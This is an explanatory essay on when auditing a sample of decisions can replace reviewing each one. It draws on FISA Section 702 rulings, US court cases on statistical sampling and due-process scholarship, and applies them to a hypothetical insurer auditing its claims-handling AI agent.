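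The NSA couldn't tell whether another 224 transactions in the sample contained domestic messages, and wanted the court to presume that none did. If all 224 did, the six-month estimate would have risen from 2,600 to about 61,000. The court agreed that the true number was probably small but refused to presume it was zero.

Most of the possible violations were among transactions that the NSA had hardly examined until the court asked about them. Its reviewers had stopped as soon as they saw that a transaction contained only one message, and the court worried that some of those messages were domestic too. After a further review, the NSA still offered no estimate, but said the domestic share should be no higher than among transactions with several messages. The court applied that share, 0.197%, to about 11.9 million single-message transactions and got about 23,000 domestic messages in six months,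 or as many as 46,000 a year.

The court approved the NSA's rules for choosing targets. It found that the rules for keeping and using the collected data did not meet the statute's requirements, and that the two sets of rules together violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. When it approved the program earlier, it had understood that collecting purely domestic messages was only a theoretical possibility. The NSA then separated the transactions most likely to contain such messages and shortened the time it kept data of this kind. The court approved the revised rules in November 2011.

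A sample of 0.4% was therefore enough to find a program deficient. But it identified only 10 of the offending transactions, and deleting those would not have protected the people affected by the others, so the NSA had to change how it handled the whole collection.

### An audit of every FBI search

Later disputes concerned how the FBI used the data. Its staff can search communications collected under Section 702 for a particular American's name, phone number or email address. The Justice Department checked these searches, but the surveillance court ruled in 2018 that the checks were inadequate. According to Just Security's *The FISA Court's Section 702 Opinions, Part II*, the department reviewed only a small portion of searches, and some FBI field offices went two years or more between visits. The records often lacked the basic information needed to recognise an improper search. The court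 saw signs that many FBI staff misunderstood the rules or were indifferent to them, and thought it "entirely possible" that further violations involving large numbers of Americans had gone unnoticed.

Overseers could have solved part of this by drawing searches at random from every office each month and insisting on better records. An earlier reform draft from the Senate Judiciary Committee would have required the Justice Department to audit "a significant representative sample". Congress instead passed the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), which required the department to audit each search that the FBI identified as concerning an American, within 180 days.

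The Act also requires an FBI supervisor or attorney to approve each search in advance, except where the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The person searching must write down the specific facts that justify the search, and the FBI must record the search term, the date and who ran it. Auditors can therefore later compare every search with the reason given at the time.

The text of the Act doesn't include Congress's reasons for rejecting sampling, but they can be inferred. An improper search intrudes on a particular American, who usually never learns of it and so can't object. The intrusion also can't be undone once an agent has read a private email. And after the 2018 ruling, it was hard to trust the FBI with checks that left most searches unexamined.

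Auditing every search had also become practical. The FBI ran 119,383 searches about Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. If each audit takes half an hour, auditing the 2025 searches would take about two people a year, while the 2022 searches would have taken about 31. The number of searches had already halved before the Act passed, so the Act can't explain the whole decline.

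The widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appears to have ended, according to an inspector general's report described in Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). The report attributed most improper searches since the Act to administrative mistakes such as typing errors. However, it relied on reviews by the FBI and the Justice Department, and the audit covers only searches that the FBI itself labels as concerning an American, so auditors never see a search about an American that an agent has mislabeled.

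Congress kept sampling in one part of the Act. The Justice Department must review every person targeted under Section 702 at least once a year, to make sure no agency meant to target a known American. The department's inspector general then audits "a sampling" of those targeting decisions. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The sample tests whether the full review is reliable but does not replace it.

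### The law since June 2026

Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House of Representatives voted down an extension (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*). Surveillance continues because the court reportedly approved another year of it in March. Such approvals stay valid until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026), and the court keeps its oversight powers until then. After that, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target unless a new law is passed.

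The 2024 Act gave the duty to audit every search its own end date of 20 April 2026, two years after enactment, or earlier if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had a process for auditing all these searches itself. It is unclear whether Congress prolonged the duty when it briefly extended Section 702 that spring. A 2026 report by the PCLOB, the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programs, listed the audit of every search as current practice.

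Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that one Republican senator described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects that a law passed next year would look very different. The plan was still unsettled on 18 November.

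More than 25 civil society groups oppose it and want the FBI to obtain a warrant or other court order before it searches for Americans' communications. A recent draft from the Senate Judiciary Committee would again require an audit of each search. Nobody in this debate seems to be proposing a return to samples. The main dispute is whether the FBI's own approval is enough or a judge must approve.

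### When a sample is acceptable

| Field | What people check by sample or by risk | What still happens in every case |
|---|---|---|
| German income tax | Random returns and flagged returns | Software check, written assessment, right to object |
| Securities firms | Most transactions and messages | Record-keeping and answers to written complaints; approval for some products |
| Financial audits | Entries in the accounts | Bookkeeping |
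| FBI searches about Americans, under the 2024 Act | Nothing; auditors check every search | Approval in advance, with an exception for emergencies, and a written reason |

Where regulators accept sampling, mistakes are mostly reversible and records are complete. A tax office can refund money, and a company can correct its accounts. Where a mistake is harder to reverse, as with an annuity, FINRA requires approval in advance. Complete records let anyone who finds one error look for others like it. The FBI's records before 2018 were incomplete, which would have weakened even a well-drawn sample.

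People harmed by a decision can usually object too. Taxpayers have a formal right to a second examination, and customers of a securities firm can complain. Investors can't ask an auditor to reopen an invoice, but the auditor's opinion doesn't decide anyone's case. Americans whose messages the FBI searches are the exception, because they generally don't know about the search.

Independence is the least strictly met of the shared conditions. Financial auditors come from outside the company, but German tax authorities run the software that selects their own random cases, and securities firms largely decide which of their own messages to read. Outside bodies still supervise the process in both fields, the state audit courts in Germany and FINRA in the United States. Outside supervision seems to be the minimum, given how much the NSA left out of its analysis before the court questioned it.

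The insurer meets these conditions for some of its agent's work. The agent pays 23,000 of the 25,000 claims a month. Overpayments mainly harm the insurer itself, so it can check a sample of payments, much as a German tax office checks returns. After reviewing the 100 refusals that claimants contest, staff have time to read another 150 claims in full. If all 150 are correct, at most about 2% of the payments are wrong, at 95% confidence. Because the money is its own, the insurer can decide whether that is good enough.

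A medical report sent to the wrong address is more like an improper FBI search than a tax error, because the patient may never find out and the insurer can't undo the disclosure. The insurer would do better to have software check the address against the customer's file before each report goes out.

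## Have courts accepted samples as proof about individual cases?

American courts regularly let government agencies use a sample to calculate how much a doctor or clinic owes in total. They are much less willing to rely on a sample to decide whether a company wronged a particular person. In these lawsuits, the court has to decide whether findings from a few dozen or a few hundred cases can apply to thousands that nobody examined. An insurer that audits 1% of its AI agent's actions and draws conclusions about the rest makes the same inference.

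### Overpayments in Medicare and Medicaid

*Chaves County Home Health Service, Inc. v. Sullivan* (Mikva, 1991) is an early appeals court ruling on this question. Medicare suspected three home health agencies of overbilling, so it audited a random sample of the claims it had already paid to each. For the largest agency, Bayonne, it examined 320 of more than 10,000 claims, calculated the share it should not have paid, applied that share to all the claims, and demanded over $1.5 million.

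The agencies objected that the Medicare statute requires a decision on each claim. They also said they couldn't appeal the refusal of claims outside the sample, because nobody had identified which ones were bad. Mikva answered that the audit had produced "a monetized estimate of the scope of a provider's overcharges", which the agencies could challenge, and had not decided any of the claims outside the sample.

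The order of events also mattered, because Medicare's contractors had considered each claim individually before paying it and the sample was an additional check. Mikva wrote that replacing the first individual review with sampling would be inconsistent with the statute. An organisation could not rely on this ruling to justify reviewing only a sample of decisions that a law requires it to consider one by one.

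Mikva gave two further reasons. Reviewing thousands of claims individually would cost too much, and small errors in an estimate tend to balance out. The second reason is convincing for an agency with 10,000 claims, since an estimate that is too harsh on some will be too generous on others, but it does not help a patient who has only one claim.

The sample creates only a presumption about the amount owed, and the provider can rebut it. The provider can contest individual decisions within the sample, as the three agencies did successfully for many claims, which reduced their bills. It can also attack the statistics, draw a different random sample that shows a lower error rate, or prove that enough of its claims were valid to make the estimate impossible. Mikva conceded that proving thousands of claims valid would be a "daunting burden", but thought reviewing them all would be just as daunting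 for the government.

*Ratanasen v. State of Cal., Dept. of Health Services* (Jones, 1993) also required that providers be able to rebut the estimate. California had sampled 300 of a doctor's 8,761 patients under Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program for people on low incomes, and concluded that he owed $124,268. The doctor argued that the state had to examine every file. The appeals court approved the sample because he had been given a chance to rebut the result. His position was weak because he had not appealed the audit when it came out and had pleaded guilty to a charge based on falsifying patients' records.

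*Court Decision Overpayment Determination Statistical Sampling* (Werfel, 2017) describes a case with a much smaller sample. Maxmed, a home health agency, had to repay $773,967 after Medicare reviewed 40 of its claims, found 39 medically unnecessary, and extrapolated from that sample. An administrative judge rejected the extrapolation, but Medicare's appeals council reinstated it and a federal district court ruled against Maxmed.

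In 2003, Congress barred Medicare contractors from extrapolating from a sample unless the government finds a sustained or high level of payment error, or documented efforts to educate the provider have failed to correct the errors. The provider can't appeal the finding of a high error level. According to *Extrapolation*, a guide from the Medicare contractor Noridian, the provider can still contest the estimate, and the contractor must have a statistician responsible for the method.

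Extrapolation in Medicare is meant for providers who seem to make many mistakes. A company that audits its AI agent usually hopes to prove that mistakes are very rare, which requires a much larger sample.

The *Chaves* ruling also has a weakness, because Mikva considered the agencies' argument "close" and rejected it by deferring to the government's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, though it left earlier rulings in place. Medicare's sampling is probably safe, since Congress recognised the practice in a law limiting it. But a government agency that wants to sample under another law that doesn't mention sampling can no longer expect courts to defer to its interpretation.

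### Trial by Formula

Courts have resisted samples more when each person in a group has a separate claim. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011) involved about 1.5 million women who accused the company of discriminating against them in pay and promotion. A lower court had suggested trying a sample of their claims, using the share found valid to estimate the number of valid claims among the rest, and multiplying that number by the average back pay in the sample.

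The U.S. Supreme Court called this "Trial by Formula" and rejected it. Under discrimination law, an employer owes a worker no back pay if it can show it had a lawful reason for the decision about her. Wal-Mart would have had no chance to show this for any woman outside the sample. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, is only a procedure, so it cannot take away a defence the company would have had if each woman had sued separately.

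Three years later, in *Duran v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2014), the Supreme Court of California considered a trial that had actually used such a formula. The case concerned 260 loan officers who wanted overtime pay. The bank said it owed them none, because state law exempts salespeople who spend more than half of their working time selling outside the office.

The trial judge had a clerk draw 20 names at random. Nineteen randomly chosen loan officers and the two who had brought the lawsuit testified, and all 21 said they worked mostly inside the bank's offices. The judge concluded that the bank owed overtime to the whole group and awarded about $15 million, or more than $57,000 each on average. The judge refused to consider the bank's sworn statements from 75 loan officers who said they worked mostly outside.

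The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment, mainly because the bank had not been able to present its defence, but it also found serious faults in the sample. The judge had chosen the sample size without help from either side's statisticians, and the court thought the choice was made for convenience. Four of the 20 people first drawn had left the lawsuit, compared with five of the other 250, and two of the four said that the loan officers' lawyers had encouraged them to leave. Loan officers with weak claims were therefore probably missing from the sample.

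The estimate was also very imprecise. It put average overtime at 11.87 hours a week, with a margin of error of 5.14 hours, or 43.3%, so the true average could have been anywhere from about 7 to 17 hours. In an earlier California case, experts for both sides designed a sample together, questioned 295 workers and reduced the margin of error to less than an hour.

The loan officers' expert gave a smaller margin of error, 13%, for the finding that everyone in the group was entitled to overtime. The exact formula for a properly drawn sample gives the same figure when all 21 people sampled qualify. Even if the judge had drawn the sample perfectly, more than 30 of the 260 loan officers could have had no valid claim. If so, at the average award, the bank would have paid them at least $1.7 million that it didn't owe.

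The court did not prohibit sampling, but it left open whether a sample can ever prove that an employer is liable to people who do not testify. It was more comfortable with using a sample to calculate damages. The law generally tolerates more uncertainty about how much someone lost than about whether they lost anything.

Rejecting the sample also had a drawback. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found that it would be unmanageable as a class action, and the California Court of Appeal (2018) agreed. More than sixteen years after the lawsuit began, any loan officer with a good claim would have had to pursue it separately.

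### The workers at Tyson

The US Supreme Court accepted a sample in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (Kennedy, 2016), even though the workers had separate claims. Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted overtime pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had never recorded that time. An expert analysed 744 video observations and calculated an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in a third.

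A second expert added this average to each worker's own recorded hours. Suppose a worker in the third department had 39.125 recorded hours over six days and had already been paid for one hour of changing. Adding 2.125 hours of changing time and subtracting the paid hour would bring the total to 40.25 hours, so Tyson would owe a quarter-hour of overtime. If the worker had only 38 recorded hours, the total would be 39.125 and Tyson would owe nothing. This method excluded 212 workers.

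Kennedy wrote that one way to justify a sample in a class action is to show that each worker could have relied on it in a separate lawsuit. The pork plant workers met this test. They did similar work in the same place under the same pay policy, and they had no better evidence because Tyson had kept no records. If all 3,344 had sued separately, each would probably have needed the same study.

The women who sued Wal-Mart would have failed the test because local managers had used their own discretion to decide pay and promotions. A woman suing alone could not have won by describing how other managers had treated other women.

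Tyson could still have argued that the study was inaccurate, but it never asked for a hearing on the study's statistical validity. The jury seems to have had some doubts, because it awarded $2.9 million, less than half of the $6.7 million the expert's calculations supported.

### False claims against the government

Lower courts have disagreed most about using samples in cases under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. Private whistleblowers can sue under it on the government's behalf. *False Claims Act*, a case note in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the Act imposes liability for each false claim separately. A sample cannot show which claims outside it are false.

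In *US v. Life Care Centers of America* (2014), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, the government accused a nursing home company of billing Medicare for therapy that patients did not need. The government wanted to review 400 patient admissions and extrapolate the results to 54,396 admissions, which covered 154,621 claims. The court refused Life Care's request to rule out sampling as a way to prove these claims. The Harvard case note criticises the court for relying partly on cases where the sample had established only the amount of a loss.

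By contrast, a federal court in Dallas rejected a whistleblower's attempt to prove liability with a sample, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Another Court Rejects Statistical Sampling* (2016). The case, *US ex rel. Wall v. Vista Hospice Care* (2016), concerned hospice care in fourteen states. The court also held that a difference of opinion about whether a patient qualified for hospice care does not make a claim false.

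Both cases depended on medical judgments about individual patients, so their facts don't easily explain the different rulings. The courts seem to have disagreed about what the Act allows. Reilly (2017) writes in a law review comment that courts have long accepted samples as proof of damages under the Act, but split when the government began using them to prove liability.

In 2017 an appeals court declined to decide whether sampling was permissible in a case against Agape, a company that ran nursing homes. The trial court had refused to allow a sample, which left the whistleblowers with between 53,000 and 61,000 claims to prove one by one, according to the National Law Review. At half an hour each, even the lower number would take 14 people a full year. After the appeals ruling, the whistleblowers could not afford to continue, the National Law Review reported.

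The best practical argument for accepting samples as proof of liability is that if the government or a whistleblower must prove every claim separately, a company that submits 50,000 false claims may be safer than one that submits 50.

### Rebuttal, records and similarity

These rulings suggest that courts tend to accept a sample when it measures a total that one party owes and that party has the records and a fair chance to rebut the result. They tend to resist a sample that would decide a person's own claim or take away a defence against it. The table compares this pattern with five of the disputes.

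| Dispute | Did the defendant have reliable records? | Could it contest the result? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health agencies | Yes | Yes | Sample accepted for the total owed |
| Ratanasen | No, he had falsified some | Yes | Sample accepted for the total owed |
| Tyson | No record of changing time | Yes | Sample accepted for each worker's hours |
| Wal-Mart | Not at issue | Not for women outside the sample | Proposed sample refused |
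| U.S. Bank | No record of hours | Not with evidence about others | Judgment reversed |

In all five disputes, the outcome matched whether there was a chance to contest the sample's result, but it did not always match whether there were good records. Neither Tyson nor U.S. Bank recorded the relevant hours, yet the sample succeeded only against Tyson. Records still matter because a company can use complete ones to rebut an estimate, and missing records give its opponents a reason to rely on one.

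Tyson also shows that a sample can sometimes help to decide a person's own claim. The workers were similar enough for the average to be evidence about each of them, and the calculation also used each worker's own hours. The bank's loan officers, by contrast, set their own schedules, and the judge applied the sample's result to all of them regardless of what they said about their work.

The False Claims Act cases fit this pattern less well. Life Care and Vista were each a single company facing a claim for money, but one court allowed sampling against Life Care, while another rejected it against Vista. So the pattern is a reasonable but not certain guide to what a court will do.

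None of these rulings concerned an AI agent, so applying them to the insurer is reasoning from precedent. The rulings are also American, and European courts have their own rules of evidence.

### A regulator's case against the insurer

Suppose a regulator suspects that the insurer's agent leaves the reasons out of some refusal letters. The agent refuses 24,000 claims a year. The regulator reads a random sample of 400 letters and finds 20 without reasons. The estimate for the whole year is 1,200 letters without reasons, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 700 to 1,800.

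A court would probably accept the estimate as evidence, because the insurer is one party, has all the letters, and can check them itself if it thinks the estimate is too high. The home health agencies were in a similar position. The regulator's case would be strongest if it only wanted the insurer to fix the agent. In the 2011 surveillance case, 10 offending transactions in a sample helped show that a whole program was deficient.

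The regulator would have a harder case if the law set a separate penalty for each violation, as California's SB 947 does for employers. The insurer could then argue that the regulator must prove each faulty letter individually, and judges in False Claims Act cases have disagreed about this argument. The regulator could avoid the dispute by having software search all 24,000 letters for missing reasons, which would also identify the people who should get a new letter.

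Wrongful refusals are much harder to prove with a sample. The agent wrongly refuses 12 valid claims a month, or 144 a year. If the regulator reads 400 refused claims and finds two wrongful ones, it will estimate 120 wrongful refusals a year, but the 95% range runs from about 15 to 430. The upper limit is more than three times the estimate. In the U.S. Bank case, the upper limit was only 43% above the estimate, and the court still considered that intolerable.

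Unlike the decisions at Wal-Mart, the insurer's refusals are all made by a single agent under the same instructions, so a court might see them as one practice. That seems right for a fault in the instructions, such as a letter template with no space for reasons. It is less convincing when the agent misreads a surgeon's letter, because in Khurdi's tests the same model could cause damage on one run of a task and none on the next.

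If the insurer had deleted its logs, the regulator could adapt the workers' argument from the Tyson case: the insurer can't object to an estimate after destroying the better evidence. This argument would be strongest if the law had required the insurer to keep the logs, as wage law required Tyson to keep records.

### A clean sample as a defence

The insurer could also use a sample to defend itself, for example by showing that it supervised the agent with reasonable care. Kennedy described a sample as a way to "establish or defend against liability", so the same rules of evidence should apply to both sides.

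Medicare has treated a low error rate as a legal defence. At the time of the *Chaves* case, it presumed that a provider had acted in good faith if it had refused fewer than 2.5% of the provider's claims in the previous quarter. Providers who acted in good faith could generally keep payments for services that Medicare didn't cover, as long as the patient also hadn't known that the services weren't covered. But this rule covered only payments between the government and its providers, so a court would not have to presume that an insurer with a low error rate had been careful with its customers.

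A claimant's lawyer would surely point out that even if the insurer's 10,000 monthly checks find no harm, the agent could have taken about 300 harmful actions. The lawyer could also ask why the insurer chose 10,000. If the reason is that its staff can read only that many, the lawyer could cite *Duran*, where the California court criticised the trial judge for choosing a sample size because it was manageable.

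The insurer would do better to choose a sample that fits the question in dispute, such as refused claims if the lawsuit is about refusals, rather than sample actions of every kind. It should also let the other side examine the full log and the program that drew the sample. English judges have objected to a company that chose and checked its document search without involving its opponent.

Auditing also carries a legal risk, because if the sample reveals a fault and the insurer does nothing, the audit report becomes evidence that the insurer knew. This is a good reason to act on the results. Avoiding audits would be a poor response, since a company that never checks its agent will struggle to show that it took any care.

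A clean sample is no defence if the insurer broke a rule that a person must approve each refusal.

### One claimant's lawsuit

Suppose the claimant whose surgeon's letter the agent misread sues for the money. The insurer replies that its audits show 99.4% of refusals are correct.

This reply would probably fail, because the claim is for payment under an insurance policy. If the policy covers the operation, the insurer owes the money however careful it was. The Supreme Court of California took a similar view of overtime in *Duran*, writing that "liability to one employee is in no way excused or established" by how the employer classified others. Likewise, an insurer that correctly refused someone else's dental claim may still have to pay for this operation.

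The audit could matter more if the claimant also sued for negligence, for instance because the delay made an injury worse. The court would then have to consider whether the insurer had supervised its agent reasonably, and a well-designed audit would be some evidence that it had. But the insurer would still have to explain what happened in this case, including why nobody reread the letter when the claimant complained.

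Kennedy's test helps explain why the audit adds so little to the dispute over payment. The workers at Tyson needed an average because there was no record of their individual time. The insurer has the surgeon's letter, the policy and the agent's log, and anyone who reads them can see whether the refusal was right. If the insurer had lost the file, it could try to rely on the audit's 99.4% figure, but it would be asking the court to let it benefit from its own poor record-keeping. Philosophers also dispute whether such a percentage can ever justify a finding about one person.

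An audit might even help the claimant. If the insurer's own sample showed that the agent misread a third of handwritten surgeons' letters, the claimant would have a strong argument for having a person reread the letter in this case. Whether the insurer had to pay would still depend on the letter itself.

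## Is each person owed something that a sample cannot give?

Someone who receives an adverse decision can fairly ask for the reasons, a chance to respond, and a remedy if the decision is wrong. A low error rate in other people's cases gives them none of these. But several legal scholars argue that these rights help few of the people who have them, and that claimants would do better if someone regularly measured an office's mistakes and fixed the causes.

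### Mashaw and quality control

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required welfare offices to offer a hearing before they stop someone's payments. The recipient can speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. In a 1974 article, "The Management Side of Due Process", the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that statistical quality control would protect benefit claimants better than hearings that few of them use. An appeal usually corrects one file, and only if the claimant has the health, time and confidence to bring it. An office that checks a random sample can find mistakes in the files of people who never complained, and may trace them to a confusing form or a badly trained examiner.

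The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, had recommended such checks a year earlier in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973). It noted that claimants often can't afford to pursue a hearing. It wanted agencies to measure the accuracy, timeliness and fairness of their decisions, and to identify the unit or even the individual official responsible for them.

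Of the 2,000 claimants the insurer's AI agent refuses each month, 12 have valid claims and 100 ask for a human to look again. If people with valid claims are no more likely to ask than the others, the 100 requests will on average include fewer than one of the 12, as would 100 refusals chosen at random. Mashaw's argument therefore depends on what the office does after it finds a mistake. For example, if staff discover that the agent misreads handwritten letters, they can search for every refusal based on such a letter.

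The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on American veterans' benefits claims, provided a large practical test of this idea. From 2003 to 2016, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often courts sent cases back, even among the cases that were reviewed.

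The program was also supposed to measure the Board's accuracy, and Ho and colleagues found that this goal conflicted with correcting errors. An office that reports its own accuracy looks worse each time its reviewers record a mistake. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the reviews to reassure Congress with "the appearance of accuracy". They still want agencies to manage quality, but with outside intervention and oversight by the people affected. These findings are strong evidence against letting an office assess its own accuracy, but weaker evidence against sampling itself.

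Mashaw himself saw a limit to statistical management. In *How Much of What Quality* (1980), he considered how to reduce the large differences between judges who decided disability claims. A quota could nearly eliminate those differences, for example by requiring every judge to approve 35% of claims each month, give or take five percentage points. He rejected this because disability insurance promises benefits to each person who qualifies, and a quota would make claimants compete with one another. An auditor who checked only approval rates would not have detected this problem.

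### Douek and decisions made upstream

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) makes a similar argument about social media. Douek wants the law to address the decisions a platform makes before any individual case arises. Lawmakers tend to demand notices and appeals for each removed post because they imagine moderators as judges who apply rules to one post after another, a picture Douek thinks is misleading.

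Suppose a platform removes posts as spam when its software is 95% confident, and an engineer lowers the threshold to 80%. The change might remove a million more posts overnight. A user who wins an appeal gets one post back, but the threshold stays at 80%. The insurer's instructions to its agent likewise affect many claims at once, and individual claimants' appeals may never bring those instructions into question.

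Kate Klonick, whose work helped shape the picture that Douek criticises, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that calling some things "systemic" and others not does not amount to systems thinking. Klonick compares a system to both the ocean and the wave. The reply has some force, because a surge of successful appeals may be the first sign that a platform's threshold is wrong. Douek's argument also suits spam filtering better than decisions about surgery, because most users can live with losing a post while the platform improves its software, but a patient may not be able to wait for an operation.

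### Huq and the well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asks whether people should have a right to have a human decide when the state grants them a benefit or coerces them. Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the person's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the lack of individual consideration when machines decide, and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none justifies a general right.

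Human decisions can be worse than automated ones. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes after pressure from the community. The people who took over found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Human decisions are also not always easier to understand, since nobody can look into an official's mind, and officials' explanations may be incomplete or insincere.

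Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and would also cover due process, privacy and equality. In a 2021 essay for the magazine Psyche, Huq explains that this is less a right to a correct decision than a right to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument. In the statistical sense, an agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims it rates as 90% likely to be fraudulent really are. An auditor can test this only across many claims.

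That answer is hard to give to the claimant whose surgeon's letter the agent misread. If the agent is well calibrated and this refusal was one of its rare mistakes, the calibration part of Huq's right has been met, but the claimant still can't pay for the operation. The claimant would have to rely on the due process part, which again means getting reasons and a chance to object.

Huq accepts that the state should not use machine decisions where it has no good measure of what it wants to predict, or where the decision requires a moral judgment. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think that decisions about people generally involve special emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready for. If so, Huq's limit on moral judgments could exclude much of what he would let machines decide. But Solove and Matsumi also warn, as Green does, that people often review software's output badly, so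 adding a human reviewer may not supply the missing judgment.

### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

American constitutional law already uses average error to decide how much procedure the government must provide. The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972, after reading reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, a state agency wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, but the agency stopped his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but the process took more than a year, so he sued, arguing that he was owed a hearing before the payments stopped.

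The US Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that courts should generally consider three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

If the test is treated as arithmetic, it requires a safeguard when the number of errors prevented, multiplied by the average harm of each, exceeds the safeguard's cost. The Constitution does not bind a private insurer, but the same calculation can be applied to one. Reviewing every refusal in full would require 17 staff, who would cost roughly 107,000 euros a month and catch about eight of the 12 wrongful refusals. Hiring them is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal does more than about 13,000 euros of harm on average. Most refusals concern dental bills,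 so the average could be lower than that even though one claimant is waiting for a heart operation.

The Court accepted this consequence. It wrote that the risk of error should be judged by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Disability decisions mostly depend on written medical reports, so the Court thought an oral hearing would add little. But back payments could not fully make up for the harm to the claimant, Eldridge. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

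The two sides also disagreed about the error rate. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed after a first reconsideration, but only 12.2% of all decisions to refuse benefits. Most of the reversals in the overall rate came at the reconsideration stage, usually within a few months. Without those, the rate was 3.3%. The Court called these figures relevant but not controlling. None of the figures includes people who lost their benefits by mistake and never appealed, which supports Mashaw's case for quality control.

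But average error determined only the form and timing of Eldridge's opportunity to respond, not whether he had one. He received the agency's reasons and a summary of the evidence, could reply in writing before the payments stopped, and had a right to a full hearing later. The Court described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticised the Court's test, which is based on error rates, for emphasising technique over the values that due process protects.

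### Reasons, a hearing and a remedy

People need reasons even when a decision is right, because without them they can't tell whether it is. Huq's best reply is that the reasons don't have to come from a human. Software can often show how a different fact would have changed the result, which may be more informative than an official's memory of why they decided as they did. This reply defeats the claim to a human decision but not the claim to reasons.

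A hearing matters because the affected person often knows something the file does not contain. Eldridge believed his back problem was arthritis. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for housing assistance. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious official looked into it.

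But many people can't make use of a hearing. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) describe American state courts where banks, debt buyers and landlords, who nearly always have lawyers, sue people who have none. The defendants have formal rights to notice and a hearing, but courts decide many cases by default because the defendant never appears. Marcus and colleagues want judges to ask more questions and courts to monitor their own error rates. They revive Mashaw's ideas to supplement hearings, which seems more defensible than using them to replace hearings.

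The argument from remedy is simpler: someone who loses money through a mistake should get it back, and a lower error rate next year would not repay them. Huq objects in the *Psyche* essay that appeals can increase the total number of errors. In one of his examples, the parents who appeal are mainly wealthy, and reviewers wrongly raise low grades that their children deserved.

The same could happen at the insurer. Suppose four of the 12 wrongly refused claimants are among the 100 who ask for review. Reviewers correct all four refusals but also give in to five people with invalid claims, so the total number of errors rises from 12 to 13. But four people receive money that the insurer owed them, and the cost of the five new errors falls on the insurer, which can spread it across all its customers. The total doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every error equally. The rise in errors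 is a good reason to train the reviewers better rather than to deny the four people a review.

### Kaminski's case for both

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, argues that the law needs both individual rights and oversight of the whole system, because no single approach can address all three of the concerns people have about algorithms. These concerns are human dignity, whether a decision rests on legitimate grounds, and harmful results such as error and bias.

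A sample is well suited to the third concern. It can show that an agent refuses valid claims from older customers twice as often as from younger ones, which no individual customer could discover. But it does little for the dignity of a customer refused without explanation. Kaminski treats the GDPR as a law that contains both approaches, and notes that they sometimes support each other and sometimes conflict. For instance, an hour that staff spend on one complaint is an hour they can't spend on the sample.

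Automation is another reason to want both individual hearings and audits. Citron (2008) points out in *Technological Due Process* that programmers inevitably change legal rules when they turn them into code, and that the public can't review the changes. One mistranslated rule can affect every applicant, so individual hearings would be a slow way to find it. Citron argues that careful quality control can "partially" replace the procedures that automation has weakened.

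### The gatecrasher puzzle

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid and 501 had climbed over the fence. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. There is no other evidence, because nobody issued tickets or saw who climbed. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than false. The chance that this spectator is a gatecrasher is 50.1%, yet almost everyone thinks the organiser should lose.

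Raising the percentage does not remove the discomfort. If only ten of the 1,000 spectators had paid, each would be 99% likely to be a gatecrasher. The organiser could then win identical lawsuits against all 1,000, including the ten who had paid. Yet a court might well accept the testimony of a single eyewitness who is right 80% of the time.

Judith Jarvis Thomson offered a causal explanation in 1986. When an eyewitness sees a spectator climb the fence and reports it, the act helps produce the evidence. The number of unpaid seats has no such connection to that particular spectator.

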